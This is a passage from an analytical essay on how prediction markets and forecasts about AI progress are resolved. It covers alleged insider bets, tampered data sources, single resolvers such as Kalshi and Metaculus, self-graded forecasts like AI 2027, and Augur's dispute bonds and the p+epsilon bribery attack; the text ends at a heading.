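Private testing also creates inside information. A lab employee who has seen a strong score for an unreleased model and knows it will launch on the 29th can buy the company's contract before anyone else has heard of the model. The ruling will still be correct in that case, but a manager who moves the launch date to win a bet changes the result itself, as in the example of the delayed antibiotic announcement. Arena's staff could be in either position, because they see scores early and decide when a rating has stabilized enough to publish.

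The people in the known cases allegedly had inside information, but nobody has accused them of changing an outcome. The Google engineer charged in May 2026 bet on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, the engineer allegedly looked up the confidential data at least twice between October 15 and December 4, 2025. The engineer first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when the internal data changed. In all, the engineer allegedly spent about $2.75 million on roughly 25 contracts and made $1.2 million.

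Access of this kind may be common. Google said that the engineer had found the material with a tool open to all employees, and that betting on it was a serious breach of company policy (Allyn, 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*). Before Google published its list, traders on Discord had noticed the account and encouraged each other to copy its bets.

On September 2, 2026, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They do not flatly deny that their client used internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, not covered by the law on financial derivatives, and that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They also say that the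 information had no commercial value to Google. That last argument has a precedent from July 2025, when an appeals court threw out the fraud conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, partly because the information was not central to the company's business. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling on the engineer's motion.

The OpenAI case never reached a court. OpenAI dismissed the employee after an internal investigation, and Gizmodo reports that the company told staff not to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Outside analysts found suspicious bets on the release dates of several products, including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The Information reported a smaller example from December 2025, when four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new language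 model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. The accounts' owners are unknown, and rumors or luck could also explain the profits.

Some people welcome informed bets because they make prices more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site because "it creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Someone who only wants a forecast of the next model release may be better off if an insider has traded, but the people on the other side of the trade are worse off. The same profits also tempt employees who can change a release date, as well as those who only know it.

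### Tampering with the source

Outside AI, several markets have paid out on data that somebody appears to have falsified. In the clearest case, Polymarket traders had bet about $1.3 million in November 2025 on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025). The market relied on an interactive map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Responsible Statecraft reports that someone edited the map to show Russian control of a key intersection, the market paid out, and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning.

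ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and apologized for it, so the false edit is certain. Its link to the bet is a strong suspicion. The institute later removed a researcher from its staff page, but its statement gave no motive. The published timings also conflict, since 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the town was marked as captured before 10:48 UTC on November 15, while ISW dates the edit to later, on the night of November 15–16 in US Eastern Time.

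Evidence suggests that someone interfered with a thermometer in Paris. Polymarket's daily temperature markets there reportedly relied on one sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6, 2026, its reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed no such heat. One user who had bet on more than 21°C made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026). A second spike followed on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting volume on each day was more than double the usual level.

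France's weather agency, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. That is much better evidence than the popular but unverified story that someone used a hair dryer. The complaint is still only an allegation, and it does not identify who was responsible.

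A music chart case is closer to Arena because users generate the numbers. In June 2026, a surge of streams took Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi had a market on whether Todd would reach number one that month, and traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. The market resolved on the first version of the chart. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, according to Castle, a company that sells protection against bots. Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the streams, and there is no evidence that Todd was involved.

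Kalshi's Arena contracts have the same vulnerability, because under their terms, revisions to the leaderboard after the check don't count. False votes would need to stay on the leaderboard only until 10 a.m. on the last day of the month. The rule assures traders that a payout is final, but it gives Arena no time to investigate a suspicious surge. Kalshi can review an outcome before it pays, and its terms set an accountability level of $25,000 per member on each contract, which gives it a reason to look at very large positions.

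Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone tampering with Arena to win a bet. Arena told Huang and colleagues, for the January 2025 version of their paper, that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard for any reason. Castle's 2026 post discusses such an attack at length but gives no example of one. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders would struggle to spot a few hundred dishonest votes. Arena has published its ranking code, so they can check the arithmetic, but it releases only a fraction of its votes.

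Such an attack would also harm people who had not bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found that traders who manipulated an asset's price to win a bet made that price less informative for everyone else. False votes on Arena would similarly mislead people who use the leaderboard to choose a model. Castle recommends keeping markets small relative to the cost of an attack and delaying settlement while the source checks for fraud. Averaging the scores over the final week would also help, because an attacker would have to maintain the false lead for days.

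## When one person or company decides

Arena supplies the scores for Kalshi's monthly AI contracts, but Kalshi reads the leaderboard and declares the winner. Many AI forecasts similarly depend on a single resolver, which may be the question's author, a platform's staff, or the forecaster who made the prediction.

A single resolver can rule within hours and at little cost, without a vote or a hearing, and one who rules often has a reputation to protect. But in Nechepurenko's terms, the direct cost of manipulation is close to zero, because a dishonest resolver has no one else to sway. Apart from trading costs, the only deterrent is the risk of being caught and punished. The design therefore works only if other people can recognize a bad ruling and punish the resolver for it.

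### The author of the question

On Manifold, the person who creates a market also resolves it, and may trade in it. Co-founder James Grugett recalls that nearly everyone thought this was crazy, including partners at the startup investor Y Combinator. He credits much of the site's success to letting users ask any question without a moderator's approval. That freedom is useful for AI forecasting. Users wrote several versions of the Olympiad question with different conditions, which a platform with slow approval might never have published.

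At first, nobody policed how creators resolved markets on Manifold. In an early FAQ, Manifold's answer to what happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly was "Nothing." It advised users to avoid markets run by people they didn't trust.

Manifold later gave moderators limited powers. Under its moderation rules, they can resolve a market with an obvious outcome if its creator is inactive or ignores a reminder for a day. If the criteria are hard to interpret and the creator can't be reached, three moderators must agree on an outcome, or they annul the market. Traders have no formal right of appeal, but they can complain to a moderator, who may correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong.

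A ruling that is "defensible, even if poorly" stands. If the creator profits substantially from an ambiguous ruling, moderators normally give the creator the benefit of the doubt the first time and issue a warning. They annul or correct the market if the fraud is very obvious or the creator does it again. These rules deal well with blatant theft but do much less about a creator who leans towards a profitable reading of a vague question, and questions about AI are often vague.

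Creators have a reason to rule fairly, because a reputation for fairness should attract more traders, and creators earn a bonus for each one. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* sets the bonus at 5 mana for each of a market's first 50 traders and 1 mana for each one after that, so a market with 1,000 traders earns its creator 1,200 mana. But one trader in the Olympiad market bought 10,000 mana of No in a single purchase, and a creator with a position that size would have far more at stake in the ruling than in the bonus.

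The same guidance excludes some markets from Manifold's competitive rankings, including those whose outcome only the creator or close friends can know. These can still count if the creator doesn't trade, gives friends no advantage and commits in advance to providing concrete evidence. The guidance also excludes markets that can never resolve, or can only resolve one way. Manifold's example is "Will all humans die by AI?"

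### Metaculus and its administrators

Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines bar question authors from giving themselves or other community members authority over the outcome. Only administrators can resolve public questions. Users may resolve their own private questions, but those scores don't affect the leaderboard. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a resolution council of one or more named people.

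The administrators have thousands of forecasters and limited time, so they normally reject a proposed question if resolving it would take them more than about 15 minutes. That is enough time to look up a benchmark score, but not to investigate whether an AI company's chemists helped its model. The limit pushes question writers towards published numbers and announcements.

Forecasters who disagree with a ruling can tag the administrators in a comment. The administrators then judge the objection to their own decision, and they sometimes reverse a ruling they later find was wrong. They demand stronger evidence from someone who complains about unclear wording only after forecasting has closed. This is reasonable, since a forecaster who noticed a flaw could otherwise keep quiet until they knew whether exposing it would help them. Metaculus also asks people who argue about a resolution, in its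 etiquette guidelines, to disclose their interest, for example by saying how many points they would win.

Metaculus administrators can leave a question unscored in two ways. According to Metaculus, they rule it "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and annul it when the facts are clear but the question is not. Annulment became a separate category in April 2023. It avoids punishing forecasters for a reasonable reading of bad wording, but it also discards their work. Administrators annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which asked when AI would overtake people at making Metaculus forecasts. The question attracted 185 forecasters and 97 comments, and the community's estimate stood at August 2032.

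If difficult AI questions are annulled more often than simple ones, a forecaster's record will mostly reflect skill at the simple ones. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore check which questions were annulled as well as the scores.

### Kalshi and the Super Bowl

Kalshi runs the exchange, writes the contracts and resolves them. According to Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, each contract names its "source agencies", such as a sports league or a government statistics office, and Kalshi's markets team decides when the evidence meets the criteria. Traders can submit a request to settle, but the team treats it as a suggestion.

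Kalshi can send difficult cases to its Outcome Review Committee, a board committee whose decisions are binding. Traders can't send a case there themselves, because Kalshi's contract terms let the company start a review "at its sole discretion". Under Rule 6.3(c), Kalshi can also settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest with provisions on trading by affiliates and voting by board members with an interest, but traders still have no independent body to appeal to.

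Cardi B's appearance in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026 tested this procedure. Traders had traded $47.3 million in Kalshi's market on who would perform, and more than $10 million in a similar Polymarket market. The rapper danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi's rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", so the dispute was over whether she had sung.

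Polymarket's market resolved Yes. Its rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and Shepstone notes that most major outlets had described the appearance as a performance. Kalshi declared the outcome ambiguous, froze trading and split the money without deciding the question, paying 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No. Kalshi's wording favored No unless somebody could show that Cardi B had sung, and No was also ahead at the last price.

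At the settlement price of 26 cents, someone who had bought Yes for 10 cents made 16 cents, and someone who had bought it for 60 cents lost 34. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes the result as essentially refunds, but a refund would have returned what each trader paid. Settling at the final price also makes the last trade before the freeze unusually valuable, because each cent is worth $1,000 to a trader with 100,000 contracts.

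The different rulings could also turn a trade that looked safe into a loss. Suppose a trader bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for a total of 95 cents. If both platforms had ruled the same way, one of the contracts would have paid $1. Instead, the pair paid 26 cents. The opposite pair, No on Kalshi and Yes on Polymarket, paid $1.74.

Kalshi had no direct financial reason to favor either side, because it would pay out $1 for each pair of Yes and No contracts whatever it decided. But it had customers and regulators to keep happy. One trader who had backed Yes filed a complaint with the CFTC seeking about $3,700.

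In other cases, concern for its reputation can lead Kalshi to correct its mistakes. In January 2026 it wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had bet on the San Francisco 49ers to win more than 10.5 games got their money back but no winnings, although the team had won 12. The journalist Dustin Gouker reports in *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* that a post about the mistake got more than a million views. Kalshi then paid the winners the full $1 per contract.

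Traders also complained that Kalshi had paid the wrong side in a 2025 market on the Oscars' television audience, but Kalshi insisted that it had not, and the ruling stood. Public pressure works best when a screenshot is enough to show the mistake. Anyone can check that 12 is more than 10.5, but a trader who thinks Kalshi has misjudged how much an AI system did without human help would have a harder time getting a million people to care.

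### What the regulator requires

Kalshi is a designated contract market, a type of exchange that the CFTC regulates. The Commodity Exchange Act requires such exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and to have rules that minimize conflicts of interest in their decisions. An exchange files its contract terms with the CFTC and certifies that they comply with the law. None of these requirements calls for the CFTC to check each outcome. After the Super Bowl, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, stressed that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency does not write.

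The attorney general of Massachusetts objected to this concentration of roles in a complaint against Kalshi, saying that the company "writes the rules for the contract" and "determines the basis for settlement". Kalshi can also amend its general rules after a difficult case. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes one such case, a market about Iran with $21.7 million in trading that Kalshi halted on February 28, 2026. Kalshi later settled the market at the last price before the person it concerned died, as the market's own rules allowed. On March 2, Kalshi filed an amendment extending that method to the whole exchange and letting its Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if necessary.

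The CFTC can overrule an exchange when it chooses to. In the summer of 2026, during a lawsuit by Michigan's attorney general, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule for certain trades. Its chief regulatory officer, Heaslip (2026), wrote in a letter that Kalshi would refund the full purchase price of positions worth less than a cent that it could not sell. The CFTC (2026) suspended the rule and ordered Kalshi to complete the trades under its normal practices. The agency was protecting the orderly operation of a national market, and a trader who disagrees with Kalshi about the meaning of "perform" can't count on the same help.

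### A resolver who also forecast

Most AI surveys involve no money, but a good rank can still help a forecaster's career. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI and the risk ratings that OpenAI would give its own models. Epoch AI counts 421 participants. Most came from AI Digest's following, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

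Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, took part as a forecaster while also deciding how questions resolved and choosing the scoring method. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Three colleagues at the project were listed by name, with Jonas Vollmer 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

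Anonymity kept Lifland from advertising a high rank, but a ruling could still help or hurt colleagues, or make the view of AI progress in *AI 2027* look better or worse. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether close decisions favored the resolver's own forecasts. It would have been better to publish those forecasts without ranking them, or to let someone who hadn't taken part decide the close cases. There is no sign that Lifland favored anyone. The survey published its reasoning, and most of the answers were numbers that other people could look up.

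| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
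| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Even the numerical questions needed some judgment. The RE-Bench ruling used Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the median forecast was less accurate than it looks. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote about the survey and was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. A single resolver can make such a correction quickly, but anyone who read only the first version would have the wrong figure.

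OpenAI's risk ratings were harder to use for settling forecasts. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, from medium to high. The median forecaster put the chance at 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Only OpenAI's rating could settle the question, so it resolved N/A.

For the revenue question, the survey gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion in annualized revenue for the three companies, but OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated end-of-2024 revenue at $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, for a total of $6.4 billion. Revenue appears to have grown 6.5-fold in 2025 with the old baseline, but about 4.8-fold with the new one.

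The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old baseline. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion and fallen short by $8.6 billion instead of $14.4 billion. On that assumption, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, had forecast about $17 billion by multiplying the baseline in the survey, and thought afterwards that the low figure might explain much of the error. Nobody disputed the final ruling of $30.4 billion, but the people who wrote the question had influenced the scores a year earlier by choosing which revenue figure to show.

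### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story about AI companies automating their own research and building superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the first months of the story with what had happened. It had no outside resolver who could overrule its grades.

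The authors estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. A value of 1 means the predicted pace. If the story reached some level of progress after six months and the real world took twelve, the value would be 0.5. This gives some credit to a forecast that was right about the direction but too early, which suits a scenario better than a pass or fail does. It is also forgiving, because a prediction that has plainly failed by its date can still count as progress at a slower pace.

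The headline result was about 65%. The authors averaged by category, such as revenue or computing power, which gave values between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected those higher figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they didn't consider that central. To their credit, they chose the method that made their scenario look less accurate.

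Some component scores depended on which version of the forecast counted. For the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' own model, but only 0.66 times the pace on an erroneous graph they had shared. Another component, uplift, is the amount by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies. Nobody can observe it directly, so the authors graded their old estimates against new ones. They had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, which made progress look slow. In the comments published by the AI Futures Project, one author replied that this had "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh.

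Readers objected more to the verbal predictions, most of which the authors judged to be on pace. In the story, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead at zero to two months but didn't name the leader, and one reader asked how they could grade the prediction without saying who was ahead. The same reader gave a B− or B to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the authors had not defined the word.

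A third objection concerned biological weapons. The authors thought AI's abilities in this area were on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their precautions. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" needing stricter protection, and that the studies behind these decisions mostly tested novices. This is the most serious objection because the authors had treated a company's caution as evidence of what its models could do.

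*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, but it also changed what was measured. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been notably slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. It split uplift into separate public and internal estimates. It also questioned whether public attention, the largest error, should have had a better measure. Old predictions have to be dropped at some point, but dropping one has the same effect as annulling it. The move from 65% to 70–90% therefore can't show by itself how much AI progress sped up.

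The grade also affects the authors' next forecast. They would expect AI to automate coding at the leading company in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Readers who disagree with the weighting can at least recalculate the grade, because the authors published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and rulings.

### Scorecards by publishers and outsiders

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and presents this as 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many of the misses are marked bluntly. In the first round, the grader simply wrote "Did not happen" next to four of them.

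The reasons given in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also show that some forecasts were generously marked correct. One forecast required an AI-generated song to reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The evidence was an earlier song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany. A second forecast said a new type of image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters.

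The report's publishers also counted as a hit a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, after broadening the wording a year later to "acquires or builds". Regrading these three hits as misses would lower the rate of full hits modestly, from 48% to 43%. Outsiders can calculate this only because the publishers gave a reason for almost every grade.

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027. Other people have since graded the series. A year after it came out, Nathan Delisle checked its estimates of computing growth and found the pace roughly right. Jamie Harris reviewed a wider range of its claims in March 2026. A third scorecard, published around the second anniversary, listed three of eight claims as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to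 judge.

The grader gave the "wrong" verdict to Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting advantage through secret methods. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were three to six months behind the best closed ones. The grader acknowledged a narrower reading, that only the very best models would stay closed, which was still true, but chose the broader one because the essay's policy proposals depended on it. One commenter replied that the claim was a miss but not a clear one.

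An outside grader doesn't need to defend the original forecast, but still has to decide what it meant. Outsiders can have interests too. The person who wrote the third scorecard runs a website that displays it, and a striking verdict may attract more visitors. They disclosed this and published the conditions for changing each grade. For example, the open-source claim would return to "open" if the gap between open and closed models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

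### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. The best system at the time could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Under the terms given in Alexander's post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best model available on June 1, 2025 would draw ten images for each of five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

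Taking the best of ten images helped Alexander considerably. If a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct image in ten, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Vitor later agreed that allowing ten images made the test too easy but stood by the bet.

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after judging that pictures from Google's Imagen satisfied three prompts. Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, asked professional graders to assess the images, and they accepted only one. They found no clear bell on a llama's tail and thought the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

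Chen's team ruled again in January 2024, for a forecasting contest that had asked whether AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. They accepted the images for two of the five prompts, one short of a win. Traders on prediction markets had been forecasting a strict grader's opinion as well as the quality of the images. They had put a 62% chance on a favorable ruling from Chen, and some were furious.

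By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had reached three out of five by Alexander's count. An outside check, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found most of its pictures convincing but raised the concern that Chen might not consider the basketball red enough. Alexander tried to contact Chen and got no answer. With no independent grader available, he let the bet run to its deadline.

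On June 1, 2025, a reader generated new images with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Alexander judged all five prompts correct. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Everyone who graded the early claim independently had found it wrong, and it would have dated the achievement more than two years too early. Alexander's reputation helped correct it because readers could count the mistakes in the pictures themselves. Gwern still used some discretion in the final ruling, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

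## Dispute bonds and escalating challenges

Escalating dispute bonds would have let readers who thought Scott Alexander had declared victory too early put money behind the opposite answer, instead of only arguing about it. Each challenge requires a larger bond than the last. When nobody is willing to post a larger one, the last answer stands, and its backers collect the money behind the losing answers.

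Dispute bonds give people who know the truth a way to profit from correcting a false ruling. But without some other way to end the contest, the side with the most money could always win. Three systems built on the Ethereum blockchain provide different ways to end it: Augur can split its own currency in two, Reality.eth can call in an arbitrator, and Kleros draws jurors at random.

### How Augur settles a market

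Augur is a prediction market platform that opened in 2018. Holders of its token, REP, decide the outcomes and earn fees for doing so. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015) explain in *Augur* that the creator of a market names a designated reporter, who has three days after the event to post an answer and stake REP on it. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone can answer. The creator then forfeits a bond in REP, which becomes the stake on the first volunteer's answer. The volunteer doesn't need any REP, but keeps the bond only if the answer proves correct.

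The first answer is tentative. During a seven-day dispute round, REP holders can replace it with another outcome, ω, by raising a bond of

B(ω, n) = 2Aₙ − 3S(ω, n)

where n is the number of the round, Aₙ is all the REP behind every outcome when the round begins, and S(ω, n) is the REP already behind ω. Any number of people can contribute. If they don't raise the full bond within the week, they get their REP back. If they do, ω becomes the tentative outcome and another round begins.

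The formula fixes the percentage return on a successful dispute. Once backers of ω have filled the bond, the total staked on ω is S + (2A − 3S) = 2(A − S), exactly twice the REP staked on all the other outcomes combined. If ω becomes final, its backers share the losers' REP and make a 50% return. Augur's second version destroys a fifth of the losers' REP, which cuts the return to 40%.

### A false answer challenged through five rounds

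Suppose a lab has published its antibiotic and the correct answer is Yes. The designated reporter has bought 50,000 No contracts at 2 cents each and reports No, with 100 REP behind it. The two sides then take turns:

| Step | Answer backed | New bond (REP) | Total behind Yes | Total behind No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | No | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Round 1 | Yes | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Round 2 | No | 300 | 200 | 400 |
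| Round 3 | Yes | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| Round 4 | No | 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Round 5 | Yes | 2,400 | 3,200 | 1,600 |

If nobody disputes Yes in the sixth week, the challengers recover their 3,200 REP and share the 1,600 REP bonded by the dishonest reporter's side, which also loses the $1,000 spent on contracts. Traders who hold Yes get the right payout, about six weeks late.

But suppose the challengers have only 1,000 REP. They can pay for rounds 1 and 3, which cost a total of 800 REP, but not for round 5. Unless others contribute, No becomes final. The challengers lose their 800 REP even though they were right, and the dishonest side gains 800 REP on top of $50,000 from its contracts. A correct challenger therefore has to judge whether enough others will contribute, and a rich opponent could scare off challengers before the first round. Augur's second version adds a pause between rounds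 once the bonds become larger, which gives honest participants more time to raise money.

The early bonds also do little to deter this attacker. If a REP token costs $1, switching the outcome back to No in round 6 would take 4,800 REP, or $4,800, which is small compared with the $50,000 the attacker could win. Someone who wanted the question declared invalid because it was too vague would need twice as much, 9,600 REP, because nobody had backed that outcome before.

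### When the token splits

If the two sides keep disputing, they reach a fork. *What is a fork?*, a guide to Augur, gives an example of a dispute that starts with 0.35 REP and alternates between two answers. The bond for round 20 is 275,251 REP, just over the 275,000 (2.5% of all REP) that triggers a fork. By then one side has put in about 183,500 REP and the other about 367,000.

Augur then creates a separate version of itself, called a universe, for each possible answer. A Yes/No market also has a universe for "Invalid", but the choice will usually be between Yes and No. REP holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to one universe and can't move them again. The universe that receives the most REP determines the payout. Anyone who staked REP on an answer during the dispute must move it to the matching universe. No other Augur market can become final during the fork.

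Holders have a reason to choose the truth if they expect traders to abandon a universe with a false history. REP in that universe would earn no fees and so be worthless. Peterson and colleagues conclude that an attack is unprofitable when

Iₐ + Iₚ < (P − P_f) × s × M

Here Iₐ is the open interest in Augur's own markets, and Iₚ is the money in outside markets that copy Augur's rulings. P is the price of REP before the fork, and P_f is its price in the false universe. M is the number of tokens, and s is the share of them that holders move to the true universe. The left side is the most an attacker could win, and the right side is the least the attack could cost. If s is more than half, the attack can't succeed, however much the attacker spends.

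The paper assumes that REP in the false universe is worth nothing, that a fifth of all REP moves to the true universe, and that the open interest in outside markets relying on Augur's outcomes is at most half the open interest in Augur's own markets. On these assumptions, all REP together must be worth at least 7.5 times (1.5 ÷ 0.2) the open interest in Augur's own markets. Augur's second version assumes that half of all REP will move to the true universe, which lowers the minimum to 3 times, but the target is 5 times to leave a safety margin.

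Nobody can measure Iₚ, and neither term on the left includes the value of a favorable ruling to an AI lab. Augur could therefore have enough REP to protect every bet on its platform but too little to deter the lab.

Settling every Augur market by fork would stop everything for weeks each time. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes a simpler version with a single dispute round, in which a challenger posts double the original bond and any dispute leads straight to a fork, so one stubborn challenger could disrupt the whole system. With repeated rounds, the threat of a fork is enough to settle small disputes.

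### Reality.eth and Kleros

Reality.eth, which has no fork, requires each new answer to carry at least double the previous bond. Each answer restarts a clock, and if the clock runs out before anyone posts another, the latest answer becomes final. The writer of a question can also name an arbitrator, who rules on the answer if somebody pays a fee.

Starting from 100, the bonds in a five-round dispute would be 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. The challengers in the antibiotic example would need 4,200 in total, compared with 3,200 on Augur. But if they ran short, they could pay for arbitration, and the fee does not have to rise with the bonds. If the arbitrator is honest and competent, this option protects a correct challenger with little money much better than Augur does.

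Liu and colleagues therefore classify Reality.eth separately from Augur. They treat its arbitrator as an operator who can correct both mistakes and manipulation, whereas on Augur nobody independent can overturn a corrupt vote. They assume the operator is honest, so Reality.eth with a biased arbitrator would have the same weakness as any single resolver.

Kleros can serve as the arbitrator for Reality.eth. People lock up Kleros's token, PNK, to become eligible as jurors, and locking up more raises their chance of being drawn for a case. Jurors who vote for the winning answer earn fees and receive some of the tokens of those who voted against it. A party who loses can pay for an appeal to a larger jury, typically with twice as many jurors plus one, so a case can go from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15. Which jurors get paid, including those from earlier rounds, depends on the final ruling.

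Appeals to larger juries help if most potential jurors are honest. Suppose dishonest people hold 30% of the tokens and every other juror votes correctly. The dishonest side has a 22% chance of a majority among 3 jurors, 13% among 7 and 5% among 15. With 60% of the tokens, its chances rise with each appeal, from 65% to 71% and then 79%. Appeals also make a wrong verdict more likely if 60% of honest jurors misunderstand the question.

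### Why voters may follow a wrong majority

Paying voters for matching the majority doesn't directly reward them for being right. Suppose each voter gets a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. Each then does best by voting the way they expect the others to vote, whether that answer is true or false. Everyone voting truthfully and everyone voting for the same false answer are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone.

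The true answer has an advantage because it is an obvious one for strangers to agree on. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling, and the proposed voting system SchellingCoin is based on this idea. The advantage is weaker when a question is commonly misread. A juror who has read the criteria closely may think the answer is No but see a 60% chance that most jurors will carelessly vote Yes. That juror's expected payoff is 0.6P for voting Yes and 0.4P for voting No. AI questions with technical conditions, such as those in the Olympiad markets, are easy to misread in this way.

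### The p + epsilon attack

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2015) described a way to exploit these rewards and credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. An attacker promises to compensate anyone who votes for the false answer and loses, paying them the usual reward P plus a small extra amount, ε (epsilon). If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing.

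| How most others vote | Vote for the truth | Vote for the false answer | Vote for the false answer, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the truth | P | 0 | P + ε |
| For the false answer | 0 | P | P |

The bribe makes voting for the false answer pay more, however the others vote. If all the voters vote that way, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the attacker covers their losses if it fails.

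The attacker needs voters to trust the promise, perhaps by locking the money in a blockchain contract. With 101 voters, a reward of $10 and an ε of $1, at most 50 people can vote against the truth when it wins, so the attacker would have to set aside 50 × $11 = $550, which could be enough to control a ruling worth far more.

### Replies to the bribery argument

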